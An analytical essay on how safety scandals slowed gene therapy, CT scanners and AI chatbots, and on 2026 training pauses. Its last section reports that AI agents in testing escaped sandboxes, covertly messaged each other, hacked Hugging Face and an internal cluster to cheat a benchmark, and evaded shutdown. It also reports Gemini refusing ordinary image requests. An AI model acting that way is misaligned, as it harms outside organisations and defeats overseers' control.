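In the year after the death, new trials fell by 17% but still outnumbered those of any year before 1999. The larger fall came in 2002 and 2003. The leukaemia cases can explain part of that fall, although the first appeared only in August 2002. The figures for the final years may also be too low, since the database relied partly on researchers to report their trials. The yearly counts leave out about one in seven of the 918 trials in the database.

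*Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) used a later version of the database. It counted 117 new trials in 1999, a peak that was not passed until 2008, when there were 120. The number then fell again before reaching 163 in 2015. The nine years it took to pass the 1999 peak are probably the best evidence for a lost decade. But trial counts only measure attempts, and almost 95% of the trials up to 2015 were in early phases, so a field could run fewer trials and still learn more.

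The approval dates also make the wait look long. The first therapeutic trial began in 1990. China approved a cancer treatment in 2003, but Europe didn't approve its first gene therapy, Glybera, until 2012. The date of the first American approval depends on what counts as gene therapy. The FDA approved Imlygic, a modified virus that attacks skin cancer, in 2015, but many accounts count Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment approved in August 2017, as the first, or Luxturna, approved that December as the first for an inherited disease.

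Investors lost interest for a time. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* says they returned in about 2012, having left because treatments "failed to materialize and problems emerged". *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* attributes a sharp decline in research funding to deaths, immune reactions and patchy regulation. The closure of gene therapy companies in those years is weak evidence that Gelsinger's death in particular caused the decline, because biotechnology shares collapsed after 2000 and money became scarce throughout the industry.

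### Vectors that did not work well enough

The rival explanation is that gene therapy took so long because its vectors were poor. The Pennsylvania trial supports this. In mice, the treatment had restored the missing enzyme to 80–90% of its normal level. In people, doses up to the one that killed Gelsinger got the gene into only about 1% of liver cells. The researchers needed to reach far more cells but could not safely raise the dose. An adenovirus also leaves its DNA outside the chromosomes, so dividing cells may lose it.

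Other diseases had similar results. By 2004 researchers had run 90 trials for disorders caused by a single faulty gene, a third of them for cystic fibrosis. Edelstein and colleagues reported lasting, useful benefits only for severe immune deficiencies such as SCID-X1. Most of the other trials produced a brief effect at best. *Development of Viral Vectors for Use in Cardiovascular Gene Therapy* reported no useful gene therapy for heart or circulatory disease 28 years after researchers first wrote about the method's promise.

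If American caution had been the main obstacle, research would probably have moved abroad. The United States accounted for 67% of the trials in the database up to January 2004, and a comparison of the two versions shows that it also accounted for 67% of those added by early 2016. This isn't a clean test, because regulators in other countries also imposed holds. Still, no country with lighter rules produced a series of cures while American research was delayed.

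The setbacks probably caused some years of delay, especially for the institute's own patients and for small companies that needed investors. But continuing to run trials at the 1999 rate with the same vectors would mostly have produced more failures, so the vectors delayed approvals more than the backlash did.

### The search for safer carriers

After Gelsinger's death, enthusiasm for using adenoviruses to treat the liver "greatly diminished", according to *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy*. Some researchers continued to improve adenoviruses by removing all the viral genes. Others turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small, unrelated virus not known to cause disease. For blood stem cells, many replaced the older retroviruses with lentiviruses. Lentiviruses also insert DNA into chromosomes, but researchers could redesign them to be less likely to switch on nearby cancer genes.

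The two versions of the trials database show the change. The last column below comes from subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones.

| Vector | Share of trials to January 2004 | Share of trials added by early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Older retroviruses | 28% | 13% |
| Adenovirus | 26% | 20% |
| AAV | 2% | 10% |
| Lentivirus | not listed separately | 9% |

Adenoviruses remained common because most trials were for cancer, where a short-lived effect can be enough and an immune reaction may help. Researchers shifted away from retroviruses more than from adenoviruses, although the retrovirus trial had produced better results.

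Wilson, who could no longer run human trials, said in 2005 that he had spent the previous few years designing new vectors. His laboratory found several types of AAV, including the one in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* (Seker Yilmaz and Gissen, 2023) describes how researchers are now trying to treat OTC deficiency itself with AAV, messenger RNA and genome editing.

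AAV had been used in only 19 trials by 2004, and researchers took years to understand the immune reactions it caused. In 2020 three patients with a rare muscle disorder died of liver complications during a trial of an AAV treatment. BioPharma Dive's *The latest developments on the gene therapy frontier* compared the deaths with Gelsinger's, but also reported that the FDA expected to approve 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year by 2025. By 2020 the field had treatments that worked, and the three deaths damaged its reputation less than Gelsinger's had in 1999.

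### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

The change of vectors suggests that an accident can redirect research toward safety, but gene therapy offers no comparison group. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a case that does. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans, which build images of the body from many X-rays. The hospital had set up the scanner incorrectly. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

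Galasso and Luo compared two groups of patents on X-ray and CT equipment from 2005 to 2015. One group covered ways to limit radiation or detect faults, and the other covered everything else. They estimated the effect of the scandal roughly as follows:

effect = change in safety patents − change in other patents

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all such equipment equally, such as a recession. Each category of safety patents gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the other categories. Without the scandal, it would have had about 1.63 a year, so safety patenting rose by about 110%. That estimate may be too high, because companies might have moved engineers from other features to safety, which would have reduced patenting in the other categories. With more distant comparison groups, including medical implants, the estimates ranged from 36% to 87%.

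Companies also brought more products to market. Applications to the FDA for radiation equipment rose by about 30% relative to other devices, though this estimate is less certain. The increase came from products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose. Doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans than they would have otherwise, and hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners. The five largest manufacturers increased their safety patenting most, including those whose scanners had played no part in the overdoses.

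Some of the new safety features were simple warnings. The most important feature was a method of building images that could cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of it since the 1970s but shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even with modern computers it was slower at first, and radiologists disliked its unnaturally smooth images. The scandal made customers willing to accept these drawbacks.

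The FDA also found that the scanner manufacturers had broken no rules, and they did not have to recall any scanners. Galasso and Luo argue that an accident tends to increase innovation overall when existing science could make products much safer, and to reduce it when little improvement is possible. Scanner makers already had a safer method, whereas gene therapists had to spend years developing theirs. This may be why scanner makers responded with new products almost immediately, while gene therapists ran fewer trials.

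An accident can also cut off supplies. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo examined companies that sold plastics to makers of medical implants. When these suppliers faced a sharply higher risk of being sued, they restricted their sales, and innovation in implants fell steeply. The implant makers could not respond by designing safer products because they had lost the materials they needed.

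## Chatbot and image-generator scandals from 2023 to early 2026

Chatbot companies' products caused several scandals between 2023 and early 2026. Governments blocked ChatGPT and Grok, families sued over the deaths of their children, and Google withdrew a feature for half a year. But no regulator halted the companies' research in those years, as the FDA had halted gene therapy trials, and the companies have not lost their supplies as the implant makers did. None of these failures was anywhere near the scale of Chernobyl, so they are mainly evidence of how AI developers fare after common kinds of failure.

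### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, exposed information about users' conversations and subscribers' payments. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, a report of this breach prompted Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, to act. At the end of the month it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training models on so much of it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

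The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) mentions a meeting with OpenAI's executives on 5 April. Within two days, the company had offered concrete measures and asked the regulator to lift the order. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) then set out conditions, with 30 April as the main deadline. OpenAI had to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent. It also had to run a publicity campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it trained its models on their data.

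ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block, The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reported. By then OpenAI let users keep their conversations out of training and gave people a form for objecting to the use of their data, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). IAPP's *ChatGPT resolves Garante's data protection concerns* noted that OpenAI had added an age check and parental consent, but that how the company had answered the complaint about its legal basis for processing data was unclear.

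Only that complaint could have threatened OpenAI's models. A regulator that rejected the legal basis for training might have ordered the company to delete data, or even a model built from it. The Garante ordered neither, but it continued its inquiry and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The company said it would appeal.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, noticed that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War and America's founding fathers as people of various races. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where this was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

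On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. It began restoring the feature in late August, first for paying customers, with a new image model, Imagen 3. This suspension lasted much longer than the Italian one, although no regulator had ordered it. Google could wait because Gemini was still useful without the feature, and a second set of absurd pictures would have been very embarrassing.

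Gemini's pictures complicate the argument that safety work prevents backlash, because the faulty tuning was meant to stop the model from reproducing racial stereotypes, as earlier image generators had tended to do. Google needed to test that precaution better, and adding more precautions of the same kind could have made the pictures worse.

### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The most serious harm in these scandals was to children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She said he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots and accused the company of knowingly offering a dangerous product to children. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders that August and paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to license the startup's technology.

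In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead. At that stage, the judge declined to accept the defence that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. That defence could have ended many such lawsuits early. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements avoided a trial and so left open how far a chatbot's maker is liable for what the chatbot tells a child.

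Character.AI also stopped building its own large models, but it had done so by early October 2024, after the deal with Google and before Garcia sued, so her lawsuit did not cause the decision. Its founders went to work on Gemini, which kept their skills in AI research.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o, the model he used, to one week so it could release the model before a Google announcement. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had violated its terms of use.

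Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. At the start of 2026 the company was still contesting the Raine case, and no jury had decided any of these claims. OpenAI had introduced parental controls, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter rules to likely minors. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, though it gave low use as the reason.

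### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Children were among the victims. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample. Another group, AI Forensics, looked at 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images showed people wearing very little, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

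Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Indonesia did so on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia the next day, according to Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). The Philippines followed on 16 January but lifted its ban after five days, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions* (2026). Malaysia's block lasted about two weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that Indonesia restored access at about the same time as Malaysia. But The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) dates the decision to 1 February, three weeks after the block began, and quotes from the ministry in other reports fit the later date.

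Indonesia restored access after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Malaysia accepted similar promises. X had by then limited the image tools on Grok's public account to paying subscribers. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X had also announced it would stop people from making such images in places where they are illegal.

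The official inquiries have lasted far longer than the blocks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to order a site blocked. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content but had not yet reached a finding. The European Commission opened an inquiry in late January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the result in December.

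Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users wrote that the people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the separate Grok app from making or viewing pornography.

The scandal did not stop xAI from raising money. On 6 January, with the scandal already in the news, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. It therefore had the money to keep training models before the first country blocked Grok. Investors had probably agreed to most of this before the scandal began, so the sum is weak evidence of how they judged it. In early February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, but that price is also weak evidence because Musk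 controlled both companies.

### Share prices after AI failures

Event studies can't measure what these scandals cost OpenAI, xAI or Character.AI, because none of the three had publicly traded shares at the time. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded, and its share price fell sharply after two embarrassing mistakes.

In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. *RealHarm* (2025), a study of failures by chatbots and similar products, reports that the mistake contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Investors were already worried that Google had fallen behind, and Microsoft had presented a search engine using OpenAI's technology the day before the shares fell. The factual error was harmless in itself,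 but it gave investors another reason to doubt that Google could compete.

Microsoft's share price suggests that investors were reacting to that worry rather than to a fear of backlash. Microsoft's shares ended the day almost unchanged, while Alphabet's fell by nearly 8% and the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 1.7%. If investors had expected chatbots' mistakes to bring strict regulation or put customers off AI, Microsoft's shares should have fallen too. By mid-May, Alphabet's shares were worth more than before the mistake.

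Alphabet's shares fell again, by more than 4%, on the Monday after Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Two months later they reached a record high, although Gemini still could not generate such images. Investors seem to have cared more about Alphabet's profits and its wider prospects in AI than about the missing feature.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) found a similar pattern in 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies lost more than large ones. Inaccurate results hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order. If investors had mainly feared a safety backlash, safety failures would presumably have hurt prices most. Recent failures also cost companies more than earlier ones, perhaps because AI had become more important to their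 business.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger estimate: an average cumulative abnormal return (the sum of abnormal returns over several days) of −21.04% for five American financial companies. With only five companies, one bad case can dominate the average. If four had lost 5% each, a loss of 85% at the fifth would produce an average loss of 21%. Companies with AI incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so some of them may have been in trouble already.

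Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. This is the closest to a measured spillover from AI incidents, but it is tiny. If financial shares as a group normally stray from the wider market by about 0.5% a day, they stray by about 0.9% over three days. An average of five such periods would still have a typical error of about 0.4%, three times the estimated effect.

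Spillovers can also distort the estimate for the company that failed, because researchers often use an index of similar companies to estimate its expected return. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD, where bad news about Intel may help AMD. If a company's shares fall by 5% and its rivals' gains lift the index by 2%, the abnormal return appears to be about −7%. If the failure frightens investors away from the whole industry and the index drops by 2%, the abnormal return appears to be only −3%. An industry-wide backlash could therefore cause an event study to understate the loss from a failure.

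### Counting reported harms

Reports of harm from AI are increasing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends mostly on news reports, numbers the incidents it adds. Its *Incident report 2025 August September October* (2025) covers numbers from at least 1153 to 1249, or roughly 100 incidents in three months. Its *Incident report 2026 May June July* (2026) covers numbers 1471 to 1618, or 148 incidents. The newer list has a category for AI agents acting on accounts, money and outside systems.

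*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined this database with two others and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. More than two thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news stories automatically and includes hazards as well as actual harm. The study leaves the connection between incidents and fines, lawsuits or share prices for later research, so we can't yet use even the largest collection to estimate how often a failure costs a company money.

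A rising count may not mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* identifies three influences on the number of reports, which one can write as a product:

reported incidents = harms per use × amount of use × share of harms reported

If AI became twice as safe per use while people used it three times as much and journalists reported twice the share of harms, the number of reports would triple (0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3). Total harm would rise by half, although the harm per use would halve. Researchers can divide the harms from driverless cars by miles driven, but no developer publishes an equally good measure of chatbot use.

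The count also gives very different events equal weight. The AI Incident Database's *Incident report 2026 February March April* (2026) lists 11 incidents of sexual deepfakes and similar abuse, and 10 in which AI damaged the credibility of legal or other formal documents, for example with fake citations. A lawyer's filing that cites one invented court case can add as much to the total as a chatbot's production of thousands of abusive images.

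News coverage can exaggerate trends in AI incidents. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud a "default business model". Four days later, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the Guardian reported the post as a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Incident counts may help explain public alarm, but they are a poor guide to how much harm AI has done.

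### Products changed while training went on

These scandals changed AI products, mainly to protect children and people whose photographs others might misuse. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to teenagers, and OpenAI added parental controls and age estimates. California passed a law in 2025 that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ofcom (2026) warned online platforms in September that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images. The European Union's ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect in December 2026.

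In about a fifth of the *RealHarm* cases that damaged an organisation's reputation, the consequences were severe, and the owner often took the system offline. The true share is probably lower, because *RealHarm* includes only failures that became public. An American charity withdrew Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, and the delivery company DPD switched off part of a chatbot that had sworn at a customer. Organisations like these can drop a chatbot easily because it is not their main business.

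*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or its owner. It found that success was often partial, reversible or narrow. Success depended partly on whether people could trace a tangible harm to someone, whether the owner had an alternative to the system, and whether regulators could enforce their decisions. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, has not complied with European privacy fines and has no office or assets in the European Union for regulators to seize. The Grok case fits this account fairly well, since the harm was obvious and easy to trace but the regulators who could impose the largest penalties were slow to decide.

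An effect on model training is much harder to find. The table lists how long each restriction lasted and some of the developer's releases and fundraising in the following year.

| Scandal | Restriction | Developer's next year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Four weeks, one country | GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023; share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from under $30 billion in April 2023 |
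| Gemini's pictures, February 2024 | About six months, one feature | Gemini 1.5 Pro generally available in May 2024; first Gemini 2.0 model that December |
| Lawsuit against Character.AI, October 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s since November 2025 | Kept running its chatbots, having already given up building large models |
| Raine lawsuit against OpenAI, August 2025 | No withdrawal; new parental controls | Share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion; GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by December |
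| Grok's images, January 2026 | Five days to three weeks, three countries | $20 billion raised in January 2026; Grok 4.20 in test form in February |

A scandal could have delayed some of these models by several weeks without the delay showing in the table, because developers release models at irregular intervals and seldom publish their original schedules. The companies also had to use some staff and computing power to fix the problems. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. There is no sign that this work delayed the company's next model.

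Competition had a more visible effect on OpenAI's priorities than the lawsuits did. In December 2025, with the Raine case and seven others pending, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to postpone several other projects and concentrate on improving ChatGPT because Google's latest model had caught up.

The restrictions also mostly didn't interfere with training. A country that blocks a chatbot deprives the developer of some users, but the developer can keep training its next model in a data centre elsewhere. Italy came closest to interfering when it questioned the legal basis for using people's data, but it settled for letting them opt out. To slow training directly, a regulator would have needed power over the data centres or the data, and none of the countries that blocked Grok tried to use such a power.

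## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the training pauses that followed

None of the countries that blocked ChatGPT or Grok stopped the chatbot's developer from training its next model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training themselves after AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

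### Two months of warnings

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many sandboxes had no internet connection, but agents could install software from a shared service. OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, begins with a training task on 8 May. The task was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files that the agent could not open. While trying and failing to get around the restriction, the agent left a file on the shared service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart came to use the service as a message board.

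By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed this and some of the messages. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the managers who dealt with a security alert in early July still did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

On 26 June agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to the test and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but those on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

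Agents were back on the internet the next day. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials for more of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

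OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned to the company's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this the next day.

The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat. Earlier training had rewarded similar shortcuts, which may have made cheating more likely. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on because the published version of the test also checks how an agent found its answer.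 OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Outsiders have confirmed part of this account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days in total at OpenAI. Their investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, so the public depends on OpenAI and the advisers it hired for information about the missed warnings in May and the takeover of the research cluster.

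### More break-ins come to light

OpenAI later found many more cases in its records. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including several cyberattacks. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia. One Australian target was Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In other incidents, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

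While OpenAI dealt with the reaction to the Hugging Face attack, it did not disclose that agents had turned a wiki page into a message board, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Meta said in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to an article reproduced in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI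 tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Anthropic blamed badly configured tests, and Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing company. At all three companies, agents reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. The attack by OpenAI's agents was the largest, but rival developers could not credibly treat it as one careless company's problem, as Airbus could with Boeing's 737 MAX crashes.

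### What stopped, and for how long

The developers' halts differed widely in scope, and most of them covered only part of a company's work.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From July; work resumed case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, probably from late July |
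| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From early August; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, as of 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 20 September to 1 October |
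| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September |

OpenAI had also paused an earlier model, which it had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, reports that staff who used the model saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended their access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

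When OpenAI first admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It announced the two-week pause only on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and said how long it had lasted but did not give the dates. Kahn puts the start in late July.

If that is right, the attack caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's other reason for caution, its finding about Astra's hacking abilities, to 6 August. By then the pause would have been under way for at least a week. The special restrictions on Astra followed that finding, and the largest training run stayed on hold because of both the attack and the finding.

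Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, described the change as "slowing the scaling" of some of the company's most advanced runs. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work, which must have slowed some of the projects they left.

Anthropic's halt is less well documented. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and tools used to train a model, so Anthropic could set aside the risky ones and train on the rest. This would have slowed the company less than stopping all training.

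### A second escape

The new controls at OpenAI failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent training on an information-search task got past restrictions on its network access and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown system did not work, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

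OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused far more than it had in the summer. According to its statement, quoted by the Press Trust of India, the pause covered training, evaluating and otherwise running its most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)". That wording may exclude the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text without tools, so the pause may not have stopped all progress towards new models.

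News reports differ on what happened. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. OpenAI's incident report dates it to 20 September, which is consistent with the company's later statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

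OpenAI used some of the 11 days to attack its own defences, setting teams of agents to break out of the restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used in popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it fixed the flaws the agents found. It now keeps frontier training off the internet, in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world".

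The company made this public on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported that their trial review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

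According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, during that month's pause, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests found the problem before customers could use the model, so the delay came from safety work rather than an accident. The two earlier incidents may still have made OpenAI less willing to accept the risk.

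OpenAI does not appear to have announced another training pause by early December. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards as layers of protection that apply from training to release.

### A few weeks against the trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024 and by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, scored 167.

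At 14 or 15 points a year, the best score would have risen from 150 to 165 or 166 by Astra's release. Astra, released a month after the two-week pause, scored a point or two above that trend.

This is weak evidence that the pauses were harmless. Astra was already powerful enough to worry OpenAI on 6 August, so most of its abilities must have come from training before the attack or soon after it. The big run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for later versions of Astra. Any lost progress should show in those versions' scores, which Epoch had not published by September.

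The loss might be too small to see even then. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Suppose the company made no progress at all on those days and no rival could overtake it. At 15 points a year, the best score would fall behind by

15 × 25/365 ≈ 1 point

The largest run was delayed longer. If the delay began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days, and the September pause brings the total to 50 days, or about 2 points. Individual models often score that far from the trend, as Astra did. Epoch's tables give scores for o1, a 2024 model, that differ by 0.4 points, or about ten days of progress at this pace.

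The index also measures only models that Epoch can test. If OpenAI withholds a finished model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the best published score may stop rising even though the company's researchers can still use the model and learn from it. Progress could then look slower than it is. The training pauses, however, could actually slow progress without any immediate sign.

A fair guess is that OpenAI lost between two and seven weeks on its most ambitious training and less on everything else. The frontier as a whole probably lost less than OpenAI did, because its rivals were close behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended. Customers therefore kept getting better models while OpenAI's training was on hold. The release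 dates don't prove that Anthropic and Google were training at full speed in September, because all of these models had been in development for some time.

Some of the burdens will outlast the pauses. OpenAI has to run its new monitors continuously, and agents that train offline cannot practise on the live internet. If these measures slow research even slightly, the delay could eventually exceed the 25 days lost to the pauses.

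### The companies applied the brakes themselves

Regulators ordered the halts that followed Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX crashes and Jesse Gelsinger's death, but no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training. Both acted before Congress had passed any of the bills then under discussion. One strong reason to stop was that their agents were doing things that would be crimes if people did them deliberately. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was, though its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Another strong reason was that an agent that can take over a company's research cluster is also a danger to that company.

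A developer that pauses training voluntarily can also decide when to resume. Boeing did not have that choice with the 737 MAX, which was grounded for 20 months in the United States. OpenAI made its own repairs, tested them with its own agents and resumed after 11 days. The second pause would almost certainly have lasted longer if OpenAI had needed approval from METR or a government agency.

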